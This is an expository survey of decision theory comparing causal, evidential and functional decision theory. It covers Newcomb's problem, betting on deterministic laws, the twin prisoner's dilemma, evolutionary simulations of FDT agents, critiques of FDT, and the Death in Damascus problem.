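1. Affirming L is better than denying it only if a > d + f.
2. Two-boxing is better than one-boxing only if 1,000,000 × (a + b) < 1,000,000 × d + 1,000, which means that a + b < d + 0.001.
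3. Two-boxing should be better however small the sum in the transparent box, so a + b can't be greater than d at all. This means that a ≤ d − b.
4. Together, these conditions require d + f < d − b, and so f + b < 0. But f and b are probabilities, which can't add up to less than 0.

The proof doesn't depend on where the credences come from. EDT recommends affirming L but taking one box. CDT with Lewis's miracles recommends taking both boxes but permits the agent to deny L. CDT with Dorr's nearest worlds recommends affirming L but taking one box in this problem, because if L still held and the agent raised her hand, H would have to be true. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* concludes that causalists must answer no to one of the questions or stop ranking acts by what is likely on the supposition that one performs them.

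Fusco accepts the proof but denies that it refutes CDT. The proof assumes that the agent has the same credences in both problems. But learning what the prizes are can change how likely she thinks she is to perform each act, and therefore what she thinks a good predictor has foreseen. She could start both problems with the same credences and finish with different ones.

In Fusco's example, someone who lives in Hoboken, New Jersey, can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if he predicted that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if he predicted that she would go. If she is 75% confident that he predicted Hoboken, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. On Skyrms's model of deliberation, she becomes more confident that she will stay, which makes staying look better still. In a separate Newcomb problem, another predictor has put $20 in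 her bank account if he predicted that she would stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus whatever he predicted. Going is always $5 better, so she goes. She therefore stays in the first problem and leaves in the second, despite starting with the same credences. If she faced both predictors at once, neither act would dominate, so a causalist would have no prior commitment to either.

This shows that an agent's starting credences needn't prevent her from choosing differently in two problems, but it doesn't explain why she should affirm L. On Lewis's account, denying L is 0.01 better no matter how confident she is that she will affirm it, so a shift in that confidence can't reverse the ranking. The defence also needs a different account of what would happen to the laws.

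### Keeping both the past and the laws

Williamson and Sandgren offer two ways to ensure that L would still be true if the agent acted differently. One is to count some *impossible worlds* among the nearest worlds, as the philosopher Daniel Nolan recommends. In such a world, the agent acts differently even though the past and the laws are the same as ours, which is a small, local impossibility. The other is to read the bet as a bet on whether *the actual world* obeys L. If our world does obey L, that would still be true of it even if she had acted differently and a miracle had occurred. Either way, affirming L is worth 0.99 and denying it 0.01.

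Someone might insist that the bet is on L itself, not on whether L is true of the actual world. Williamson and Sandgren reply that, without impossible worlds, this isn't a genuine decision, because what each bet would pay could then depend on which one she took. Schwarz, who suggested a similar approach in a 2014 blog post, wondered how an agent using impossible worlds could assign a value to a contradictory outcome.

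Gallow has also proposed an account of counterfactuals on which neither the past nor the laws would have been different had the agent chosen otherwise. Normally, if certain things would have been true, whatever follows from them would have been true as well. Since the actual past and laws entail the actual choice, anyone who holds both fixed while supposing a different choice must give up this rule or accept a contradiction. That is a serious drawback, though perhaps an acceptable one if both counterfactuals seem obviously true.

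Keeping the past and the laws fixed helps with Betting on the Laws but not with Betting on the Past. If H's truth value would be the same whichever bet the agent took, the $10 bet is still $9 better. Sandgren and Williamson's *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020) deals with this by changing the decision rule. Under their *selective* causal decision theory, an agent gives no weight to an outcome if she is certain that she could bring it about only by breaking the laws.

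In one example, Simone is 99% sure of a proposition about the past. If she bets on it, she wins a car worth $10,000 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. But she knows that if it is true, it and the laws together determine that she won't bet. CDT values the bet at 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90. Under the selective theory, Simone ignores the outcome in which she wins the car, so the bet is worth −$10 and she should decline. If the agent in Betting on the Past is certain of L, the same rule removes the outcomes of winning $10 and losing $10, and so recommends the bet that wins $1. The rule removes no outcomes from an ordinary Newcomb problem, where the selective theory still recommends taking both boxes.

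In the original case, though, she is only *almost* certain of L. Sandgren and Williamson leave open what she should do then. If only certainty allows her to ignore an outcome, the selective theory goes back to recommending the $10 bet if she has any doubt. If high confidence is enough, any threshold seems arbitrary.

Kment gives a counterexample to the selective theory in which the agent is certain of determinism. A coin tossed yesterday had a 40% chance of landing heads. The agent can raise her arm or keep it down, and P is the proposition that yesterday's state and the actual laws determine that she keeps it down. If she raises it, she gets $1 if P is true *or* the coin landed heads. If she keeps it down, she gets $1 if P is true *and* the coin landed tails. Raising her arm means that P is false, so she has a 40% chance of winning. Keeping it down means that P is true, so she has a 60%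 chance, and she should therefore keep it down. But whichever she does, winning and losing are both compatible with the laws, so the selective theory has nothing to ignore. Like ordinary CDT, it scores raising her arm 0.4 higher than keeping it down.

### Letting the context decide

McNamara thinks CDT goes wrong because causalists use the same standard of nearness in every case. Suppose you decline a bet on heads while a random coin is in the air, and the coin lands heads. It seems true that you would have won if you had accepted, although the coin landed after you chose, so its landing isn't part of the past that Lewis's account holds fixed. We hold the result fixed because it is what we are interested in and you had no influence on it.

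On McNamara's theory, each decision is associated with a question, and the answer to that question must be the same in the nearest worlds as in the actual world. The possible answers must be causally independent of the agent's options and compatible with all of them, and each answer must determine the outcome of each option. In Betting on the Laws, the question is whether L is true, so affirming L is worth 0.99. In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money is in the opaque box, so two-boxing is $1,000 better, as usual.

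Betting on the Past raises two questions. One is whether H is true, and keeping the answer to that fixed favours the $10 bet. But one can also organise the same payoffs mainly by whether L is true:

| | L true | L false, H true | L false, H false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $1 bet | Wins $1 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |
| The $10 bet | Loses $1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |

The $10 bet no longer dominates, and an agent who is almost certain of L will prefer the $1 bet. She can't keep the answers to both questions fixed, because H and L together rule out the $10 bet. McNamara therefore lets neither question restrict which worlds are nearest. This leaves open which worlds those are, so he spreads the agent's credence over every way of ranking worlds by nearness, so that her credence that an act would lead to an outcome equals her credence in the outcome given the act. CDT then agrees with EDT and recommends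 the $1 bet.

McNamara's theory gives the intuitive answers, but those answers depend on which questions a decision raises. McNamara says Newcomb's problem doesn't raise the question whether the predictor is right, because only backtracking counterfactuals hold the predictor's accuracy fixed. He adds that this accuracy may not be independent of the agent's options, because she must believe she has the power to make the prediction wrong. So he needs a firm distinction between the power to falsify a prediction and the power to falsify a law. In Elga's version of Newcomb's problem, where the million depends on H, the questions about H and L compete as they do in Betting on the Past. McNamara's theory should therefore recommend taking one box there, which amounts to answering no to Elga's question about two boxes.

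### Weighting EDT and CDT

Kment holds that an agent should keep fixed every fact that her decision doesn't causally affect, including the laws. She should also evaluate each option on the assumption that these facts allow it. If she is certain that they determine her choice, to assume that they allow an option is to assume that she takes it, so she should use EDT. If she is certain that they don't determine her choice, she should use CDT. Otherwise, the expected utility of an option A is

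w × (EDT's value for A if the facts determine her choice) + (1 − w) × (CDT's value for A if they don't),

where w is her credence that the facts determine her choice, given that they allow A.

In Betting on the Past, this favours the $1 bet if she is certain of determinism. In Betting on the Laws, it favours affirming L as long as which acts are possible has no bearing on whether L is true. Kment describes a case where it does have a bearing. The agent gives a credence of 0.6 to L being true and determining that she denies it, 0.1 to L being true and determining that she affirms it, and 0.3 to L being false and leaving both acts open. Her overall credence in L is therefore 0.7. But if she assumes that affirming L is possible, her credence in L falls to 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. If she assumes that denying L is possible, her credence that L is false is 0.3 / 0.9, or about 0.33. Since the second figure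 is higher, on Kment's theory she should deny L even though she thinks it is probably true, a result he finds plausible on reflection.

In Newcomb's problem, with a 99% accurate predictor and a credence of 0.5 in a full box, Kment's formula averages EDT's values ($990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two) with CDT's ($500,000 for one box and $501,000 for two), giving EDT's values weight w. If w is the same for both acts, one-boxing is better when w exceeds about 0.001. By this formula, even a causalist who thinks determinism very unlikely should take one box.

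Kment also considers the objection that his advice changes too abruptly. If the agent is certain that the unaffected facts give one of the acts a 99.99% chance without guaranteeing it, one-boxing is worth only $500,000, and its value stays the same however close the chance comes to 100%. Once she is certain that the facts determine her choice, the value jumps to $990,000. Kment replies that the relevant credences jump as well, since only then can she infer from the fact that an act is possible that she will perform it. This explains where the jump comes from, but it is still hard to believe that the last 0.01% of chance should matter so much.

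### Whether the agent's motives would have been different

Schwarz raises a further puzzle about the moments just before a choice. An agent normally acts as she does because of what she believes and wants. Schwarz asks whether those beliefs and desires would also have been different if she had acted differently, and both answers cause problems.

Suppose the agent's tastes or character would have been different if she had chosen otherwise. A diner who prefers white wine would then have ordered red only if she had liked it better, in which case she would have enjoyed it. If she relies on this counterfactual, she may overrate red wine, which she doesn't in fact like. Similarly, Professor Procrastinate might have accepted the invitation only if he had been more conscientious, and then he would have written the article. That makes accepting look like a good idea, but he would not write the article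 as he is.

If the agent had chosen otherwise with the same motives, she would have acted against them, as if her hand had slipped. But an act was supposed to be open to her because what she does depends on what she believes and wants, and in this case that connection has failed. Holding her motives fixed can also make an option look worse than it is. A student who is inclined against medical school might ask what would happen if she enrolled. With her present motives, she would probably drop out. But if she actually decided to enroll, it would probably be because she had come to want to be a doctor, and she might well finish.

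Pearl's interventions have the same drawback. They cut the causal arrows from the agent's beliefs and desires to her act, so her motives stay the same but no longer explain what she does. This matters when the outcome also depends on what she will want later or on whether she acted for a reason, but not when it depends only on the act, as when she picks up a box.

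## Choosing the output of a decision function

Pearl's interventions cut the link between an agent's act and the reasoning behind it. An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) makes the cut further back. She treats her choice as the output of a mathematical function from beliefs and goals to acts, and she considers what would happen if the function returned each possible output. Anything else that depends on the output changes with it, including a good prediction of what she will do. FDT therefore changes both the list of options and what would happen under each.

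### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference between CDT and FDT with the philosopher C. S. Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. If the word "box" appears twice on a page, there are two tokens of one type. Under CDT, the agent varies a token, the act she is about to perform, while under FDT she varies the type, which may have tokens elsewhere, such as in the mind of a predictor.

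*Functional Decision Theory* uses the term *subjunctive dependence* for the link between physical systems that compute the same function. Suppose two working calculators on opposite sides of the world are adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure the other shows it too, because both displays depend on the sum. The link is weaker if a calculator might malfunction, but it doesn't disappear. Similarly, a predictor with an accurate model of the agent works out what her decision function returns, and the agent later works out the same thing herself.

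Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe who copies the answer from a calculator in Paris would have written something else if the display had been different. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. Yudkowsky and Soares think the correlation between the lesion and smoking is like the one between the colours, because a lesion doesn't work out what anyone will decide.

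They support this with an argument that starts from CDT. Suppose that before the predictor makes his forecast, a causalist can bind herself to take one box, and that before any cancer spreads, she can bind herself not to smoke. She will make the first commitment, because it would cause the box to be full, but not the second, because it would do nothing for her health. So the two problems differ even by her standards. But she can reply that the difference matters only before the forecast, and that in Newcomb's problem she chooses after it.

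### The rule

Write V for the payoff and E for its expected value. The three theories tell the agent to choose the act *a* that maximises:

- EDT: E(V given Act = a)
- CDT: E(V given do(Act = a))
- FDT: E(V given do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P stands for the agent's credences, G for her graph of what depends on what, and x for what she has observed. "FDT(P, G, x)" is the name of a node in the graph that represents the answer the FDT rule returns for exactly these inputs.

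The rule's reference to itself is harmless because the agent can have a node for the output without knowing its value, just as someone can write "the thousandth digit of pi" without knowing the digit. The logician Stephen Kleene showed in 1938 how to build structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a graph showing what depends on her function's output. They would have preferred an operation that takes any mathematical statement and gives the probabilities of everything else if that statement were true, but they didn't know how to define one. Pearl has methods for inferring causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody had a method for inferring the non-causal arrows that FDT also needs. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

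The three formulas give the same value when the act is correlated only with what it causes. Most everyday choices roughly meet this condition, so the theories rarely differ on them.

### Newcomb's problem, the twin and the lesion

In an FDT agent's graph of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the output node to her act and to the prediction. The prediction determines what is in the opaque box, and the act and the box's contents determine the payoff. A separate node represents whether the predictor makes a mistake, which has a probability of 0.01. If she sets the output to "one box", she takes only the opaque box, which is 99% likely to be full, so the expected payoff is $990,000. If she sets it to "two boxes", she takes both, but the opaque box is only 1% likely to be full, so the expected payoff is $11,000.

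EDT gives the same figures as FDT, but an FDT agent, unlike an evidentialist, can still compare the options when she is certain which one she will choose.

Her supposition holds fixed whether the predictor makes a mistake. If she is in W1, where she takes one box and finds it full, she would have been in W4 had her function returned "two boxes". Two-boxing therefore doesn't dominate. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that every way of supposing an act has its own notion of dominance, so dominance can't serve as a neutral test of which way is right.

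An FDT agent who can predict that she will take one box is 99% sure that the million is there, but she doesn't switch to taking both boxes to gain another $1,000. When she considers taking both, she supposes that her function returns "two boxes", and under that supposition the million is probably not there. She reasons this way because she thinks it makes no sense to vary her act while holding fixed the output of the function that produces it, not because she believes that her choice causally affects the past.

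The *twin prisoner's dilemma* replaces the predictor with the agent's twin, a psychological duplicate. The two sit in separate rooms, and each chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. David Lewis showed in 1979 that this problem has the same structure as Newcomb's, with the twin's cooperation in place of the million in the box. CDT recommends defecting, which is $1,000 better whatever the twin does. In the FDT agent's graph, arrows run from a single output node to both acts, so cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000. EDT also recommends cooperating, because it is evidence that the twin cooperates too.

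An FDT agent can cooperate with a twin who is not an exact copy. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, considers a game in which mutual cooperation is worth 7 to each player and mutual defection 4, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets 1. If the other player's choice matches the agent's 80% of the time, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2. With these payoffs, an FDT agent cooperates if the choices match more than 75% of the time. She defects against someone whose decision function is unrelated to hers.

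In the smoking lesion problem, there is an arrow from the output to the act but none to the cancer. Setting the output to "smoke" leaves the risk of cancer unchanged, so FDT recommends smoking. A complete model, however, must also explain how a lesion could affect whether someone who follows FDT smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares let the lesion change her preferences. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her with the lesion and −$1 without it, but she can't tell which preferences she has. The model then has two decision functions, and the lesion determines which one controls her. If p is the probability that she has the lesion, the function that values smoking at $1,000 assigns smoking an expected advantage of p × $1,000, because its output determines her act only if she has the lesion.

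The paper calls the smoking lesion problem badly confused and advises philosophers to abandon it. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking would not be correlated with the lesion and an evidentialist would have no reason to avoid it. The problem counts against EDT only if the agent doesn't know that the people around her decide differently from her.

### Where each theory changes the model

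Anna Salamon's blog post *Decision theory* compares three nodes that an agent might set: its act, its "innards" (the physical circuitry between its senses and its movements), and the output of the abstract computation it carries out. The choice of node determines what the agent "could" do, since its alternatives are the possible values of that node. The choice also determines what "would" happen, because the agent has to treat the node as independent of everything that isn't downstream of it.

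Setting the agent's innards and setting her decision function's output have the same result in Newcomb's problem if the predictor scanned her brain. The results differ when she plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of herself that has never examined her. Her circuitry has no physical effect on the copy's, so she defects if she sets her innards but cooperates if she sets the output of the computation they share. The same method gives the verdicts on the smoking lesion problem below, though the tickle defence may change EDT's verdict.

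| What the agent does to her model | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on her act (EDT) | One box | Cooperate | Refrain |
| Sets her act (CDT) | Two boxes | Defect | Smoke |
| Sets her innards | One box | Defect | Smoke |
| Sets her function's output (FDT) | One box | Cooperate | Smoke |

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) questioned whether CDT can find the best act using a graph that represents the act as a single, unanalysed node. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses graphs that also represent the mechanisms behind each variable, and derives a taxonomy of decision theories from these graphs.

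Topper makes a similar comparison without starting from a choice of node. He argues that we can't take the probabilities in the formula for expected utility as given. Suppose f is a deterministic procedure that always finds the best act, and the best act in situation x is b, so f(x) = b. To find that b is better than c, the procedure has to work out what would follow if f(x) were c, even though f(x) is actually b. So the probabilities in the formula are answers to counterfactual questions, and an agent needs a method for answering them before she can calculate expected utility.

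Topper describes each theory as starting from the known facts, adding the supposed act, and adjusting the rest to fit. An EDT agent adjusts everything correlated with the act, while a CDT agent adjusts only the act's effects. An FDT agent adjusts those effects and whatever else depends on the same decision function. Topper concludes that EDT alters the facts most and CDT least, with FDT in between.

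This ordering fits the problems in the table but fails when the agent has seen what is in the boxes. An EDT or CDT agent who sees the million imagines it there whichever act she considers, but an FDT agent who sees it imagines that it is probably missing when she considers taking both boxes.

### A population of agents

Topper would rather judge the theories by their results than by how natural their suppositions are, so he made them compete. He started with equal numbers of FDT agents, Cooperators (who always cooperate) and Defectors (who always defect, and who stand for followers of CDT). Random pairs played the game with payoffs of 7, 4, 10 and 1, after each player received a signal about the other's type that was right 90% of the time.

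Under these conditions, FDT agents cooperate only when the signal indicates another FDT agent. In the first generation they score 6.8 on average, compared with 6.1 for Defectors and 3.1 for Cooperators. Topper simulated 10,000 agents who played 100 games in each generation. He then copied 1% of them, favouring high scorers, removed 1%, favouring low scorers, and changed the type of 0.1% at random. FDT agents took over the population.

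They did so only when the signal was accurate enough. At an accuracy of 60% or less, FDT agents always defected and spread no faster than Defectors. They began to win at about 65%. They also won when Defectors started with a majority of about nine to one, but not if Topper switched off the random changes of type. He concludes that FDT never does worse than CDT in this game.

That depends on who else is in the population. An impostor that gives off the FDT signal but always defects would get 4 from Defectors, 10 from Cooperators, and 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 from FDT agents. Its average in the first generation would be 7.8, a full point more than FDT agents score. Topper's populations contain no impostors, so his agents never have to distinguish those who share their decision function from those who only look as if they do. A causalist can also agree that an agent benefits from being recognisable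 as a cooperator, and still deny that this is a reason to cooperate once the signal has gone out.

Evolution could also produce cooperation by changing what agents want. Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that cooperating dominates for a CDT agent who cares about the other player as much as about herself. In Topper's game, her cooperation would raise the two players' total from 11 to 14 if the other cooperates, and from 8 to 11 if the other defects. But such agents would behave like Cooperators, who came last. To do better, they would need to care only about players who were likely to cooperate with them.

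### Predictors who don't model the agent

William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that FDT recommends taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem. The predictor can make his prediction without modelling the agent's reasoning. He might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, or he might look up what the agent did in the past. He might paint the transparent box her favourite colour, so that she will struggle to leave it behind. None of these methods seems to involve computing her decision function, so an FDT agent should treat the prediction as merely correlated with her act, like the lesion, and take both boxes. But the intuition in favour of one-boxing doesn't seem to depend on the predictor's method.

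Several people who replied to the essay accepted the conclusion but denied that it was a problem. If the predictor looks only at nationality, the agent's reasoning doesn't affect what is in the box, so she may as well take the extra $1,000. One added that EDT may lead to the same choice, because an English player who knows that English players never find the million can't expect to find it by taking one box.

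This reply works when the agent knows her category and how the predictor uses it, but it doesn't cover someone who knows only that the predictor is usually right. Neal's researcher, who predicts from secret statistical categories, could put a participant in that position. If she knew that the forecast came from statistics alone, EDT would recommend taking one box, and FDT would presumably recommend taking both. Neal thinks that real predictors would have to work this way unless they were extremely accurate, so FDT and CDT give the same recommendation in the versions of the problem that would be easiest to stage.

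In his comments on MacAskill's essay, Abram Demski suggests that even statistics may depend to some extent on the agent's function. Suppose that 10% of Scots grew up with a certain fairy tale, and that the tale is part of why a Scottish agent takes both boxes. If her function had returned "one box", the other Scots who grew up with the tale might have taken one box too. But Demski concedes that a shift of this size might not change the forecast.

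MacAskill also objects that FDT draws a sharp line between predictors and other physical processes, where there isn't one. If a physical process, like the lesion, influences both an agent's choice and whether the opaque box is full, FDT recommends taking both boxes. But if the process gradually becomes more sophisticated until it counts as a predictor who reasons about the agent, FDT must at some point switch to recommending one box. It is hard to believe that a tiny physical change could matter so much.

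Some replies point out that all expected utility theories have switches like this. If the price of one hotel slowly rises above that of another, a traveller should at some point change her booking, but at that point the two hotels are almost equally good. If subjunctive dependence were all or nothing, the comparison would jump from a $1,000 advantage for two-boxing to a $979,000 advantage for one-boxing. FDT avoids the jump only if the dependence comes in degrees. The advice would then change when supposing a different output shifts the probability of a full box by 0.001, at which point the options are equally good. Yudkowsky and Soares say that imperfect models weaken the dependence, but they don't explain how to measure it for something that is only partly a model.

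### Whether two machines compute the same function

MacAskill's deepest objection is that no fact determines whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer, but if it marks positive numbers in the foreign country, the two calculators do the same calculation in different notation. Nothing inside the calculators determines which description is correct. MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm is also a matter of interpretation, so FDT gives no definite advice even when the predictor simulates the agent.

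One reply is that the algorithms need only be *isomorphic*, meaning that the steps and outputs of one correspond to those of the other. If the simulation prints "une boîte" where the agent would say "one box", she can pair the two outputs and suppose them together. The pairing isn't arbitrary, because the predictor fills the box when the simulation prints "une boîte", and the agent cares about what is in the box.

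This seems to deal with the calculators, but correspondences are easy to find. If the standard is loose enough, some part of the American economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm. She would then have to suppose that the economy changes along with her choice, though the match is plainly irrelevant to what she should do. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must exclude such matches, and considers this one of the main obstacles to finding one. He adds that FDT shares the need for an account with anyone who thinks that suffering depends on which computations a brain performs. That gives us a reason to look for an account, but no evidence that one exists.

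Even when everyone agrees what a program's symbols mean, people disagree about when two programs express the same algorithm. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* defines an algorithm as a class of programs that are essentially the same. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) argues that no precise equivalence relation between programs captures the ordinary notion, because reasonable people disagree about cases and the answer can depend on what the algorithm is for. FDT partly avoids this dispute by referring to functions. Two programs that sort a list by different methods compute the same function, and that is enough for subjunctive dependence.

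But two people, or two programs from different designers, rarely compute exactly the same function. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that a full statement of FDT requires a notion of similarity between algorithms. Even exact copies can have different inputs. If the agent is in a red room and her twin is in a blue one, then strictly speaking her graph needs two output nodes, one for each colour, and she sets only one of them.

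A critical post from June 2026, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, sketches a way for her to connect the two. She takes the record of steps by which the function reaches "cooperate" in her situation, and swaps "red" and "blue" throughout. The result is still a valid record of the function's steps, so the function also returns "cooperate" in her twin's situation. The same argument applies to "defect", so she can suppose that they will choose alike.

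The swap works because the colours don't affect the payoffs. It fails if the copies have different roles with different payoffs. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* uses such cases to argue that someone who expected to be copied and given a role would not commit in advance to the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares formalised. This conclusion is awkward for them because they object to CDT partly on the grounds that its followers would want to stop using it.

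*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* describes a problem for agents who approximate FDT with similar but not identical algorithms. Each agent intervenes on the output of her own algorithm. The other agent's output is highly correlated with it but isn't downstream of it, so the two may fail to cooperate. The post recommends conditioning on the output of one's algorithm instead of intervening on it, which would preserve the correlation. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of FDT along these lines, but say that nobody has defined the conditional probabilities it needs for outputs that the function doesn't actually return.

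Demski's general defence is that CDT also needs someone to supply a graph. He imagines a robot playing against an exact simulation of itself, and suspects that the robot would more easily learn that it controls the simulation than that the two run on separate computers and are causally independent. He may be right, but a causalist would say that the robot had learned something false. Causalists can also point to Pearl's methods for testing the arrows in their graphs.

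### Supposing that FDT recommends an act

Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, thinks they are unclear about what the agent supposes. The paper often treats "if I took one box" as equivalent to "if FDT recommended one box", although the first concerns a single act and the second concerns everyone who ever follows FDT in that problem. If they were equivalent, FDT would be a version of the theory that Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper proposed, combined with an unusual view of counterfactuals. It would imply, for example, that someone looking at an ordinary empty box would find a million dollars in it if she took only that box. Schwarz thinks this is false on the most natural reading, though he allows that a backtracking reading is possible.

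The two suppositions also differ in FDT's treatment of blackmail. An FDT agent may refuse to pay because blackmailers avoid people who refuse. When she evaluates refusing, she therefore mostly considers worlds where nobody blackmails her and she has nothing to refuse. Schwarz advises Yudkowsky and Soares to drop their claims about what would happen if the agent performed the act, and to say only that she supposes a certain output. This fits their formula, which contains no supposition about the act.

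A drawback of the amendment is that it makes FDT's options unlike those in Schwarz's account of what an agent can do. "I take one box" meets his Ability condition even for a two-boxer, who would decide to take one box if she had different beliefs. But different beliefs would be a different input to the decision function, and no decision could make the function return a different output for its actual input.

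Schwarz also asks what else should stay fixed. Suppose FDT recommends one act in this problem and another act in a different problem. If the agent supposes a different output here, does FDT's recommendation in the other problem stay the same? If not, she might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different situation. The formula has a separate node for each input, so the answer depends on whether arrows connect these nodes, and Yudkowsky and Soares give no general rule for drawing the arrows.

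In his *Procreation* case, having a child would make the agent miserable, but she has reason to think her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose a good life is worth 20 to her, a miserable one 10, and never having existed 0. Let r be the probability that she would not have existed if FDT had recommended against having children. Having a child is then worth 10 and remaining childless is worth (1 − r) × 20, so FDT recommends having the child if r is above 0.5. A follower of CDT reasons that she already exists, so she remains childless and has the better life.

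One commenter replied that her father can't have faced quite the same problem, since his own existence would have to depend on his choice in the same way, and so on back through his ancestors. Schwarz answered that she only needs reason to *believe* that he did. Another commenter objected that the case gives followers of the two theories different prospects, because a CDT agent's existence never depended on what FDT recommends. That makes the case a poor way to compare the theories, but it doesn't make FDT's advice easier to accept. An agent who follows it accepts a miserable life to secure an existence she is already certain of.

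Finally, Schwarz asks why the supposition has to be about a mathematical function. The agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which is an ordinary proposition that might have been true. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar idea, in which she supposes that she uses a different decision function. They object that the predictor examined her actual function, so she would also have to imagine him predicting as if that function behaved differently. Their objection isn't convincing in Newcomb's problem, because if she had been a different kind of agent, the predictor would have examined that kind of agent. It is more convincing in the case of her twin, who could have stayed exactly the same even if the agent had been different. An agent who used Schwarz's supposition would then take one box but defect against her twin, as Salamon's agent does when she sets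 her innards.

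## Coins, plans and policies as options

In Newcomb's problem, the agent can't gain anything by tossing a coin, because Nozick's predictor leaves the opaque box empty if he expects her to let a random event decide. Other problems with predictors have no such clause, and a theory's advice can change once a coin is among the options. The advice can also change if the options are plans, or *policies*, which assign an act to every observation the agent might make.

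### Death in Damascus

A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says that he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that he was surprised because their appointment had always been in Aleppo. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) traces versions of this story back to the ninth century. Gibbard and Harper turned it into a decision problem in 1978. In their version, Death wrote the name of a city in his appointment book weeks ago, using very reliable predictions, and the agent dies only if she is in that city tomorrow.

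In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, survival is worth 1,000, the journey to Aleppo costs 1, and the agent is certain that Death foresaw her choice.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1,000 |
| Go to Aleppo | 999 | −1 |

Neither act dominates. Let q be her credence that she will go. Since she is certain that Death foresaw her choice, q is also her credence that he will be in Aleppo. CDT holds his location fixed, so staying is worth 1,000q and going is worth 999 − 1,000q.

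If q is 0.1, staying is worth 100 and going is worth 899, so she has reason to go. But as she becomes more confident that she will go, she also becomes more confident that Death will be in Aleppo. When q reaches 0.9, staying is worth 900 and going only 99. At q = 0.4995, each act is worth 499.5, and on Skyrms's model her deliberation can reach equilibrium there. Joyce thinks she may then choose either act, while the philosopher Frank Arntzenius thinks CDT determines only what she should believe at that point.

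Under EDT and FDT, staying is worth 0 and going is worth −1, so she stays. On Joyce's view, she may instead pay the fare of 1 to travel to a city where Death is certain to be waiting if she goes.

The web article *Death in Damascus* describes a way to take money from a causalist who doesn't revise her credences while she is choosing. When she chooses a city, she can also buy a $1 ticket that pays $11 if she survives. If she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, the ticket seems worth $5.50, so she buys it. Once she has chosen a city, she expects to die there and will sell the ticket back for a cent. Letting her keep reconsidering doesn't solve the problem, because she can't stand by either choice.

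### Paying for a coin

Arif Ahmed's 2014 paper "Dicing with Death" adds a merchant to the story who sells tosses of a fair coin. If the agent buys a toss, she will go to Aleppo if the coin lands heads and stay in Damascus if it lands tails. Death can foresee whether she will buy the toss, but not how the coin will land.

Let d be her credence that Death is in Aleppo, which needn't equal her credence that she will go there now that she has a third option. Before the merchant's fee, CDT values the coin at

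½ × 1,000d + ½ × (999 − 1,000d) = 499.5.

The coin's value is the average of the values of staying and going, so it can't be higher than both. If the merchant charges any fee, at least one of those two options is better than buying the coin, so CDT never recommends buying it.

EDT values the coin at 499.5 minus the fee, because someone who tosses it has an even chance of surviving, wherever Death is. Staying is still worth 0, so an evidentialist would pay almost 499.5 for the toss. An FDT agent would pay as much, since Death's forecast depends on her decision function but the way the coin lands doesn't. Ahmed thinks the person facing this choice should obviously pay a small fee for an even chance of survival, and concludes that CDT is false.

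One causalist reply is that she already has the equivalent of a coin. William Harper argued in 1986 that an agent whose reasoning ends in a tie becomes a chance device herself, because something other than her reasons must break the tie. If Death can't foresee how the tie will break, she gets an even chance of survival without paying the merchant. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, thinks she would then be right to refuse the merchant's offer, as CDT recommends.

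Schwarz takes this further in a blog post also called *Dicing with death*. If Death can foresee neither the coin nor the tie-breaker, both theories give her an even chance of survival, but EDT may have her pay for that chance. If he can foresee only the coin, EDT does worse, because it lets her simply decide on Aleppo and die there. CDT has a problem only if Death can foresee the tie-breaker but not the coin.

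In that case, Schwarz argues, remaining undecided isn't stable either, because an undecided agent is certain to die and would rather do almost anything else. If she is confident that she will toss the coin, she thinks Death is about equally likely to be in either city, so she could have the same chance of survival without paying. CDT therefore endorses none of her options. Schwarz finds this awkward but not absurd. If the fee were the loss of both her arms, he points out, paying it would look much less obviously right, although EDT would recommend it if she valued her life enough. He also allows that causalists may need an extra rule for choosing among unstable options. The measure he suggests favors the coin, so he concedes much of what Ahmed wanted.

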